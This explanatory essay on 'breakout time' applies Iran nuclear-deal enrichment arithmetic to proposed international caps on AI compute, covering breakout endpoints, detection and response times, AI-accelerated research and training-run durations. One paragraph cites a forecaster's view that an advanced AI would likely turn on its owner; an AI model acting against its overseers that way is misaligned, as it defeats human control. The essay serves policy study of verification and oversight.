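# Breakout time and covert development under international limits on AI compute

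## What breakout time means in nuclear and AI arms control

Breakout time is how long a state needs to reach a capability that an agreement forbids, once it decides to abandon the agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control and became widely known through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme that kept it about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, who later wrote that the year should leave enough time "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons".

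Several groups have since proposed international limits on AI computing power. No such agreement is in force, but the proposals face the same problem. A party that leaves still has its chips, researchers and models, so the agreement protects the others only if they can notice and respond before that party reaches its goal. People disagree about how much warning the others would need and about when an AI breakout would count as complete. The nuclear case is easier to start with because anyone can check the calculation of its breakout time.

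### The enrichment calculation

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically run on fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. Iran raises the uranium-235 share with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) at high speed and split it into an enriched stream and a depleted one, called the tails.

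Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort needed to enrich uranium. IEER (2004) explains that the number required depends on both the concentration of uranium-235 wanted in the product and how much uranium-235 is left in the waste.

The first is a mass balance. The usual target is 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as a "significant quantity", roughly one bomb's worth. Take the product at 90%, the natural feed at 0.711% and the tails at 0.3%. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the feed is

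25 × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 5,460 kg of natural uranium,

of which about 5,430 kg ends up as tails. The second step gives each stream a value per kilogram according to its concentration x, written as a fraction: V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

25 × 1.76 + 5,430 × 5.77 − 5,460 × 4.87 ≈ 4,800 SWU

The JCPOA let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type. At roughly 0.9 SWU per machine per year, they deliver about 4,550 SWU a year, so producing 4,800 SWU would take a little over one year.

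Published figures agree with this reasonably well. The Washington Institute, a Middle East policy think tank, put the enrichment needed for one bomb at about 5,000 SWU and the observed output of an IR-1 centrifuge at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. That range alone puts the breakout time anywhere from about 11 to about 15 months. The WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Downblending* gives 200,000 SWU for a tonne of 93% enriched uranium at the same tails assay, or 5,000 SWU for 25 kg. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* lists a breakout time of one year for 5,060 machines fed with natural uranium.

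All of that assumes Iran starts from natural uranium. If it already holds enriched material, much of the work is done, because most of the separative work goes into the early stages, where the centrifuges have to process tonnes of gas to remove most of the uranium-238. The same formula gives the following for 25 kg of 90% uranium.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | SWU still needed | Time on 5,060 IR-1s |
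|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | none | 4,800 | just under 13 months |
| 3.67% (the JCPOA limit) | 64% | 1,700 | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 90% | 460 | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | 110 | 9 days |

These ideal figures assume tails at 0.3% uranium-235, enough starting material and no time lost rearranging the machines. The third row matches the rule of thumb in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), which puts enrichment to 20% at about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. The time in the second row is longer than Iran Watch's estimate of 2.9 months for the same machines on low-enriched feed. Wasteful operation would explain the gap, because a state in a hurry can leave 1% uranium-235 in the tails and finish in about three months, though it then needs about 1,200 kg of low-enriched UF6. Institutes also differ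 in their estimates for low-enriched feed. For the 9,000 machines that Iran was running before the deal, Iran Watch gave 1.6 months and the Washington Institute gave three.

This is why the JCPOA capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. Iran could keep 300 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, about a third of the amount needed for one bomb. By the arithmetic above, starting with that stock would save about 940 SWU, or two and a half months of enrichment, so the ideal breakout time under the deal was closer to ten months than twelve.

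Engineering assumptions close the gap. A newsletter post, *Coming Up Short*, considers a case in which Iran starts with 5,000 SWU of running capacity and the permitted stockpile, then installs two more groups of about 170 centrifuges each month. Iran would have enough 3.67% material after seven months and would need just under two more months to enrich it to 90%. Reconfiguring the centrifuges for higher enrichment brings the total closer to a year, though the post acknowledges that this step is not fully rigorous. Other estimates make their own assumptions about breakages and material lost in manufacture. The "one year" figure was therefore a rounded judgement based partly on a solid calculation.

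### The fall in Iran's breakout time

Before the interim deal of 2013, analysts estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20%. The 2015 nuclear deal (JCPOA) cut its installed centrifuges to 6,104 for ten years and allowed 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For fifteen years, it also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the enriched uranium stockpile at 300 kg. The US estimated that these limits would keep breakout time at twelve months or more for at least ten years.

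President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and estimates of its breakout time fell quickly. Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and International Security, calculated 3.8 months in February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. By March 2022 a State Department official was giving the Congressional Research Service's figure of as little as one week. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a House hearing that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days, The Express Tribune reported. A US intelligence report of November 2024 described a stock large enough, with further enrichment, for "more than a dozen nuclear weapons". The airstrikes of June 2025 have left the state of the programme unclear.

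Going back to the deal's limits on equipment would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran would have kept the knowledge it had gained. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran had learned too much from operating better centrifuges in the meantime.

### Material, weapons and hidden sites

Besides enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have to convert the gas to metal, cast and machine a core, surround it with high explosive that compresses it evenly from all sides, and, for a usable weapon, fit the result to a missile. In 2015 American intelligence estimated that this additional work would take one year, assuming Iran could do most of it in parallel with enrichment. Since enrichment was also expected to take about a year, the whole path to a weapon would take about a year.

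By 2022 the enrichment part had dropped to a week or so, while a State Department official still put weaponization at about a year. Other estimates differed. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said "several months" in 2023 without explaining his assumptions, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated two years. If weaponization did take about a year, the total time to a weapon had hardly changed, but outsiders could observe less of it. Inspectors visit the large halls where enrichment happens and can weigh the product. The Arms Control Association points out that the later steps are easier to hide and harder to measure. A short breakout time for material therefore removes the most dependable part of the warning.

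Everything so far describes an *open breakout*, in which a state uses its declared sites and equipment to violate the agreement, and others can see it soon after it starts. A state could instead build secretly, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls a "sneak-out". Here, *sneakout* means a violation with hidden equipment at hidden sites, which others may not see until late. The US government long judged this the more likely route for Iran, although neither it nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran secretly produced bomb material.

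The one-year figure counted only declared centrifuges, so it did not cover sneakout. Caps on declared machines and stocks lengthen an open breakout, but finding a hidden plant is a job for inspectors and intelligence services, which is why the JCPOA added a right to inspect undeclared sites. A State Department official described the breakout figure to the Congressional Research Service as a metric for structuring the talks that was also helpful in "selling it politically". It would be a mistake to treat the figure, or the AI estimates modelled on it, as more precise than that.

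### From uranium to computing power

For the AI version of the calculation, researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Policy proposals convert other chips into *H100-equivalents* (H100e) to add up mixed stocks.

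Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. *Post-training* is any later training that improves the model, including reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good results. A *compute cap* is an agreed limit on computing power that can apply to a single training run, a cluster of chips or a country's stock of chips.

AI breakout time can be calculated in the same way as nuclear breakout time, by dividing the work to be done, now measured in FLOP, by the rate at which the available chips can do it. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week and would need two years for 10^24. The models a party already holds correspond to the enriched stock, because the party doesn't have to repeat the work that went into them. As with the JCPOA, it matters which quantity is capped. A limit on FLOP per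 run keeps a party's models weaker, which leaves it more work to do in a breakout. The limit doesn't affect how fast the party could do that work once it stopped obeying, which depends on how many chips it has.

The analogy is strongest for hardware. Few companies design advanced AI chips, Nvidia and Huawei among them, and only a handful of firms, such as TSMC in Taiwan, can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) judges that data centres above 100,000 H100e would be hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. Nobody has tested this judgement against a state that was trying to hide a site, but it implies that these data centres are at least as easy to detect as centrifuges, which fit in a modest building.

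The first problem with the comparison is existing stocks. Iran had never built a bomb, and the JCPOA cut its installed centrifuges from about 18,000 to 6,104. The states that matter most for AI already have frontier models and enormous numbers of chips, which serve ordinary customers every day. An agreement that bans some kinds of training but lets the chips keep running leaves the means of breakout in place. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to their own plan. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chips and the factories, but they accept a shorter breakout time to keep the benefits of existing AI.

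Software is also much harder to account for than uranium, because a trained model is a file that can be copied, whereas an inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium gas and know that no duplicate exists. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP in training. Anyone could download the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of many of these models for free, and no treaty can recall those copies.

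The deepest difference, to my reading of the evidence the least tractable one, is that the amount of work isn't fixed.

Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural feed takes 4,800 SWU, and that requirement doesn't change over time. The FLOP needed to train a model to a given capability, however, has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues adopt. A fixed FLOP cap therefore permits stronger models each year unless research slows. Models can also speed up that research, since a capable model can write code and run experiments for its successor. Enriched uranium shortens the path to a bomb but doesn't make centrifuges work faster. There is no settled estimate of how strongly models speed up research or will in the future.

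In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, adds that the motives for breakout differ. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, but he thinks an advanced AI built under present conditions more likely than not would. Leaders who believed him would be less tempted by AI breakout than by a dash for the bomb, though it is unclear whether they would believe him.

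### Two proposed regimes

Most of the estimates in this field refer to one of two proposals. The stricter is a draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a little below the roughly 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. To cover weights already in circulation, it also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be registered and moved to a declared facility within 120 days. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. These thresholds are the drafters'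 best guesses. A cluster of 16 unregistered H100s would take two years to reach the training limit, while a declared data centre with 10,000 could pass it in little more than a day unless the inspectors prevented it.

The other is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026. It is a scenario running to 2040, offered as a recommendation and expressly not as a prediction; the project gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. As Alexander (2026) summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Computing power keeps growing inside those sites. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities in step, then stop for some years in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.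 They try to hold back progress in algorithms throughout. The growth in chips could make breakout more dangerous. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times the computing power it would otherwise have had. Plan A therefore calls for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. Tom Davidson, who criticises the build-up, calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". The follow-up note *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes that a version which limited compute instead of algorithms would meet his concern and be easier to enforce.

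## What counts as a completed AI breakout, and how much warning others need

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because they agreed to measure it as the time needed to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. That figure is a convention, and a skilled designer could make a bomb with less. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and a given mass means roughly the same thing in every country. No amount of computing power or test score provides a comparable standard for AI, so anyone estimating an AI breakout time must first choose an *endpoint*, the capability or event that counts as completing the breakout. For the same country with the same chips, one endpoint gives a breakout time of a day and another may give years.

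### Four candidate endpoints

The simplest definition of a completed breakout is a training run above the cap. A large declared data centre would pass the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about a day, so by this definition any state that has one has a breakout time close to zero. Some existing models were also trained with more compute than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A run just over the limit might give a state little that it couldn't already download, but after a few years of better algorithms it might give a good deal more.

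Outsiders cannot count FLOP, but inspectors with access to the chips and the training code can. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book that warns of extinction from superintelligence, uses the same thresholds. States would have to hand over the training code before starting any run above the lower threshold, and supply saved copies of the model on request. The cap is therefore a good tripwire but a poor measure of danger, since Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. If the cap is too high, a developer can train a dangerous model without breaking a rule. If it is too low, harmless work triggers warnings and governments learn to ignore them. The drafters would rather set the cap too low, and their treaty presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence.

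AI companies already use a different kind of threshold, based on specific dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has one level for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for novel weapons (CB-2). In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. So AI has already reached one such endpoint, and nobody has a good estimate of how much more training today's models would need to reach the next one.

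A model can be tested for a capability only once it exists and testers have access to it, and by then a state may have what it wanted. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of dangerous models. They argue that once a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, an agreement has to control everyday use as well as training. A list of named capabilities can also omit the one that turns out to matter.

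Most people who propose a cap worry mainly about AI that automates AI research, because such a system could improve its own successors. But "automates" can mean several things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions, either of which can occur without the other. Research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is *self-sustaining* when AI alone keeps speeding up progress, with no growth in staff or chips.

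By the automation measure, today's models are partway there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the process.

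Even invited evaluators struggle to tell whether a developer has reached this endpoint. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Anthropic had concluded in August that its models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. This is the best available measurement of how long detection takes at this endpoint, and it comes from a company that gave its evaluators access.

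If a breakout counts as complete only at full automation, estimates of breakout time may be too long, because much of the speed-up can come earlier. METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May of Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that the report overlooked this possibility and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The last candidate is a decisive military or economic lead. This is what other states actually fear, but it is the least useful candidate for timing a response. A lead is decisive when other states can no longer do anything effective about it, so a government that waits for proof of one has waited too long. Nobody knows how far away such a lead is. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output, and they consider a self-sustaining acceleration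 more likely to come first in the narrow kind. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. A state could have very fast AI research and, for some time, gain little economic or military benefit from it. It could also turn a small technical edge into a large gap in power, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues also take seriously.

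It is probably most practical to use two of these definitions together. Exceeding the cap would serve as the warning, because inspectors can see it. Breakout time would be the time needed to reach automated AI research, because that may be the last point at which others can still catch up. The Iran deal worked this way. Enriching uranium above 3.67% was the visible violation, and the one-year breakout estimate was the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb.

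### The warning condition

An agreement gives useful warning only if

breakout time > detection time + response time.

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until others have convincing evidence of it. Response time is how long they then need to decide and act effectively. If a breakout takes twelve months and a response takes nine, others must detect the violation within three.

Breakout time starts when a state decides to leave the agreement, but the state can spend the first part of it on things the agreement allows, such as hiring AI researchers or preparing data. Other states can't detect a violation during this period because none has occurred. If legal preparation takes four months of a twelve-month breakout, they have eight months to notice and respond.

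The IAEA has built this reasoning into its inspections. Its *timeliness goals* state how quickly inspectors should detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material, depending on how close the material is to a bomb. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for either material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The goals are based on estimates of the time needed to turn each material into bomb components: about a week for metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

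Even these goals don't always satisfy the warning condition. Monthly inspections could miss a rapid conversion of highly enriched metal into finished components. The nine-day enrichment from 60% uranium to weapons grade in the previous section's table would also fit between two monthly visits.

By the same logic, how often an AI developer is checked would depend on how much work it has left to complete a breakout. A site that can pass the training cap in a day needs continuous monitoring, while a visit every few months could be enough for a site with only 16 H100e. Setting goals for the automation endpoint in the same way would require an estimate of how far each party's best model is from it, and there is no agreed estimate.

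### From detection to action

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that arms-control planners had put great effort into detecting violations and very little into what would follow. A government tempted to cheat fears the consequences of discovery, not discovery itself, so better detection doesn't deter it if it expects a weak response. It can often predict one, because the evidence will be ambiguous, the injured countries will have reasons to play it down, and rearming will be expensive and unpopular.

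Iran became a test case four decades later, when an Iranian exile group revealed in August 2002 that the country was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz.

| Date | Event | Months since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Exile group reveals the Natanz site | 0 |
| February 2003 | IAEA inspectors visit it | 6 |
| September 2005 | IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the UN Security Council | 42 |
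| July 2006 | Security Council demands that Iran stop enriching | 47 |
| December 2006 | First UN sanctions | 52 |

Counting all 52 months as response time would be unfair. Iran suspended enrichment for much of that period while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and nobody thought a bomb was imminent, so governments used the time they had. But the sanctions did not end the programme, and the nuclear deal's limits took effect only in January 2016, more than thirteen years after the programme was exposed.

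Response time has several parts, and each can go wrong on its own. The first is attribution, which means establishing who committed a violation and on whose orders. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand equipment, and the IAEA took about two years to conclude that this was largely true. With AI, governments would have to work out whether an illegal training run was state policy or the work of one company, and whether a jump in a model's ability came from banned training or from permitted improvements.

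On paper, decisions can be quick. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the agency's director-general could tighten the FLOP limits immediately for thirty days. A council of 15 states would decide whether to keep the change, seeking consensus for 24 hours and then voting by simple majority. Since the quorum is ten, six votes could be enough. Inspection teams would have to be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

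Those rules cover limits and inspections, and getting governments to act together against a violator is likely to take much longer. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the initial members of the governing council, and are also the two states most able to break out. If one broke out, the other could not expect the council to condemn the violator and would have to build a coalition against a country that most of the coalition's members trade with.

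The action then has to work before the violator reaches the endpoint. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and leave open stronger measures to disrupt the project. An export ban does little against a state that already owns the chips it needs, and economic sanctions take years to work. Faster options include resuming one's own training, which abandons the agreement, and military force, which brings the danger of a first strike. If the parties agree in advance on what counts as proof and what each will do, the earlier steps of attribution and decision might be shortened to weeks, but planning does not make sanctions take effect sooner.

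### A target of two to three years

An essay published in September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, applies the Iran approach to an AI pause. It proposes setting the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to dangerous capabilities, meaning fully autonomous self-improvement, the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons, or both. This limit would change as circumstances did; for example, if someone leaked a method that made training more efficient, the authority might lower the limit and order the most capable permitted models destroyed.

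The author aims for a breakout time of three years in order to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year. One year is somewhat arbitrary, as the author admits (many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year). The other two years are a margin for error, and the author doesn't claim that anyone needs them to respond. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

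Both examples assume that the estimate could be three times too long, which seems reasonable given how little anyone knows. But then a breakout estimated to take two years, the lower end of the target, could take only eight months, which is less than the author's one-year minimum. Only the three-year target would still leave a full year.

If detection takes sixteen weeks, as it did when METR examined a cooperative company, a year leaves about eight months to attribute the breakout, decide on a response, build a coalition and act. A prepared coalition might manage that, but the process that followed the exposure of Natanz took far longer.

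More seriously, existing models may already put the target out of reach. The author guesses that full self-improvement is one to two years away at current rates, and so would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. But the author estimates that freely downloadable models, which nobody can recall, trail the leading ones by only six to eight months. Deleting the best models would therefore add less than a year to anyone's breakout time unless the agreement also cut the number of chips available.

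### Whether the last stretch goes fastest

The essay's main reason for a wide margin is that AI helps to build AI. Its author argues that getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability will be quicker than getting from 60% to 80%. If so, extrapolating from past progress overestimates breakout time, and the error grows as the permitted level rises.

Cunningham and colleagues give this claim a testable form. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities. One is how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort buys. They put it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Another is how much a given rise in efficiency adds to capability, about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold improvement. The remaining one, and the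 hardest to measure, is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself, which requires

added research effort per point > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Models at the time had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the product comes to a little under 0.6. On this estimate, each improvement helps produce the next, but progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people or chips.

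That condition applies to a breakout by a state cut off from new chips, because its other inputs are fixed. The paper's appendix gives another reason such a state's progress might slow. Some algorithmic improvements may help only in larger training runs, in which case a fixed stock of chips limits capability however good the algorithms become. The appendix also notes that researchers may have favoured such algorithms because computing power kept growing, and might find others if it stopped.

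The 9% figure is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true figure lower. They also think the return is rising, so an average over 16 points may understate today's return.

Anthropic's documents from the summer fit the cautious reading. According to the Opus 5 card, the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and the Opus 5.5 card, released in September, showed no sustained doubling of the company's research pace. In November, METR reported that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, The Indian Express). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

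The estimated doubling depends on how the data are analysed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The share due to AI, perhaps 80%, is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted many of the conclusions and defended the redactions as a way to keep a roadmap from competitors.

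Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She also writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

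A doubled pace of research doesn't by itself show that acceleration has become self-sustaining. Research can double in speed and then stay at that speed, whereas self-sustaining research would keep getting faster with no new inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a formal model in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. The best hint of compounding comes from METR's interviews and informal polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the 15% rule, that doubling would signal self-sustaining acceleration only if the two models were less than about five index points apart. This calculation also takes self-reports at face value, which METR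 has warned against.

So the evidence doesn't yet show that the last stretch is the fastest for a state working with a fixed stock of chips. It does support the wide margin, because breakout estimates based on the older trend may already be too long. If research now runs at twice its 2024 pace, a breakout that the older trend puts at two years would take one, even if the pace never rises again.

A state working in secret might not get the full speed-up. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A covert project could still read published work, but there would be less of it under an agreement that restricts research.

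## How long an open breakout takes from a known chip stock

In an open breakout, a state gives up secrecy and can use all its declared chips. Other governments know roughly how many there are, so they can calculate how long the state would need for a training run of a given size. The time needed for work before and after the run is much harder to estimate, and for a state with a large stock it is probably longer than the run itself.

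The state first has to expel the inspectors and remove any restrictions on its chips. It then connects the chips into a large enough cluster, runs experiments to choose its training method, carries out the final run (the large training run that produces the model), and finishes with post-training and testing. The final run is the only step whose duration can be calculated with a simple formula.

### The final run

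days = target FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

A reasonable target is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware and training, estimates that xAI used this much compute to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. This was Epoch's largest published estimate in September 2025, and its summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year later. Someone has probably trained a larger model since, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and companies disclose little about their newest ones. Sixteen months of growth at that pace from Grok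 4's level would bring the largest run to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

With 100,000 H100e at 990 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, a state performs

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day,

so a run the size of Grok 4's takes 146 days. The table gives the same calculation for other stocks and other rates of utilisation. The company figures are median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI.

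| Chips (H100e) | Days at 15% | Days at 40% | Days at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 390 | 146 | 103 |
| 500,000 | 78 | 29 | 21 |
| 615,000 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 24 | 17 |
| 1,190,000 (Anthropic) | 33 | 12 | 9 |
| 1,500,000 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,743,000 (OpenAI) | 22 | 8 | 6 |

Utilisation matters about as much as the chip count. The 57% column is based on Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated took 246 million H100-hours to train. Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the peak output of that many hours gives 57%. Both the hours and the FLOP figure are estimates based on vague statements from xAI, so the true rate could well be different. The 15% column is the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips.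 An inspector who counts chips in H100e would rate the two as equal, although a state with H800s might need twice as long for the same run.

The table also assumes that all the chips work on one run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so a run using only the research half would take 17 days, compared with eight using all of it. No company would shut down its products for eight days to finish a run nine days sooner, but a government attempting a breakout might order it to.

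The largest rows in the table need more chips than a company usually has in one place. xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, its largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A state with more chips than that would have to either accept a longer run at one site or split the run between sites, where slower connections could cut utilisation.

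Companies normally spend months on a final training run. Large runs around the time of Llama 3, in 2024, lasted up to about 90 days, and Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that no run should last longer than about nine months. The estimate assumes a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date, with a fixed number of chips. Starting later leaves less time to train but allows better algorithms and hardware, which together improve about fourfold a year (3 × 1.35 = 4.05). The effective compute of a run of L years is then proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is highest at L = 1/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and on the current trend frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027.

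That limit comes from commercial reasoning. A state in an open breakout has to finish before others can stop it, so it would put as many chips as it could on a single run. A state with only 100,000 H100e would still need 146 days, which is an ordinary length for a company's run.

### Taking control of the chips

Removing the inspectors takes days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A government can order them out and disconnect the cameras, as North Korea did within about ten days at its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002. Locks built into the hardware could make this stage much longer. Without such locks, removing the inspectors mainly alerts everyone else that the breakout has begun.

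A state could also leave legally by giving notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months, roughly the time the fastest builder so far took to complete a frontier data centre. Finke is considering a country outside the agreement that has just acquired chips and still has to house them, and four months lets the members stay ahead of it. The notice period gives much less protection against a member that has already installed its chips. With about 122,000 H100e, a member that began training on the day it gave notice could finish a run the size of Grok 4's before the four months ended.

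The time it takes to gather the chips depends on where they are. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of those were running. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of them, and the rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller AI companies. A government that wanted those chips for one run would have to take them from many owners and might have to move them.

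Two companies' installation times suggest how long it would take to move the chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it needed about three months from the delivery of hardware to its first revenue, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Berg and Ho (2025) report in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, and that 16 months is usually considered very impressive for such a project. If a state already had a building with enough power and cooling, gathering its chips there might therefore take anywhere from a few weeks to four months. These were commercial installations of new equipment, though, and nobody has dismantled working clusters on this scale and rebuilt them elsewhere in a hurry.

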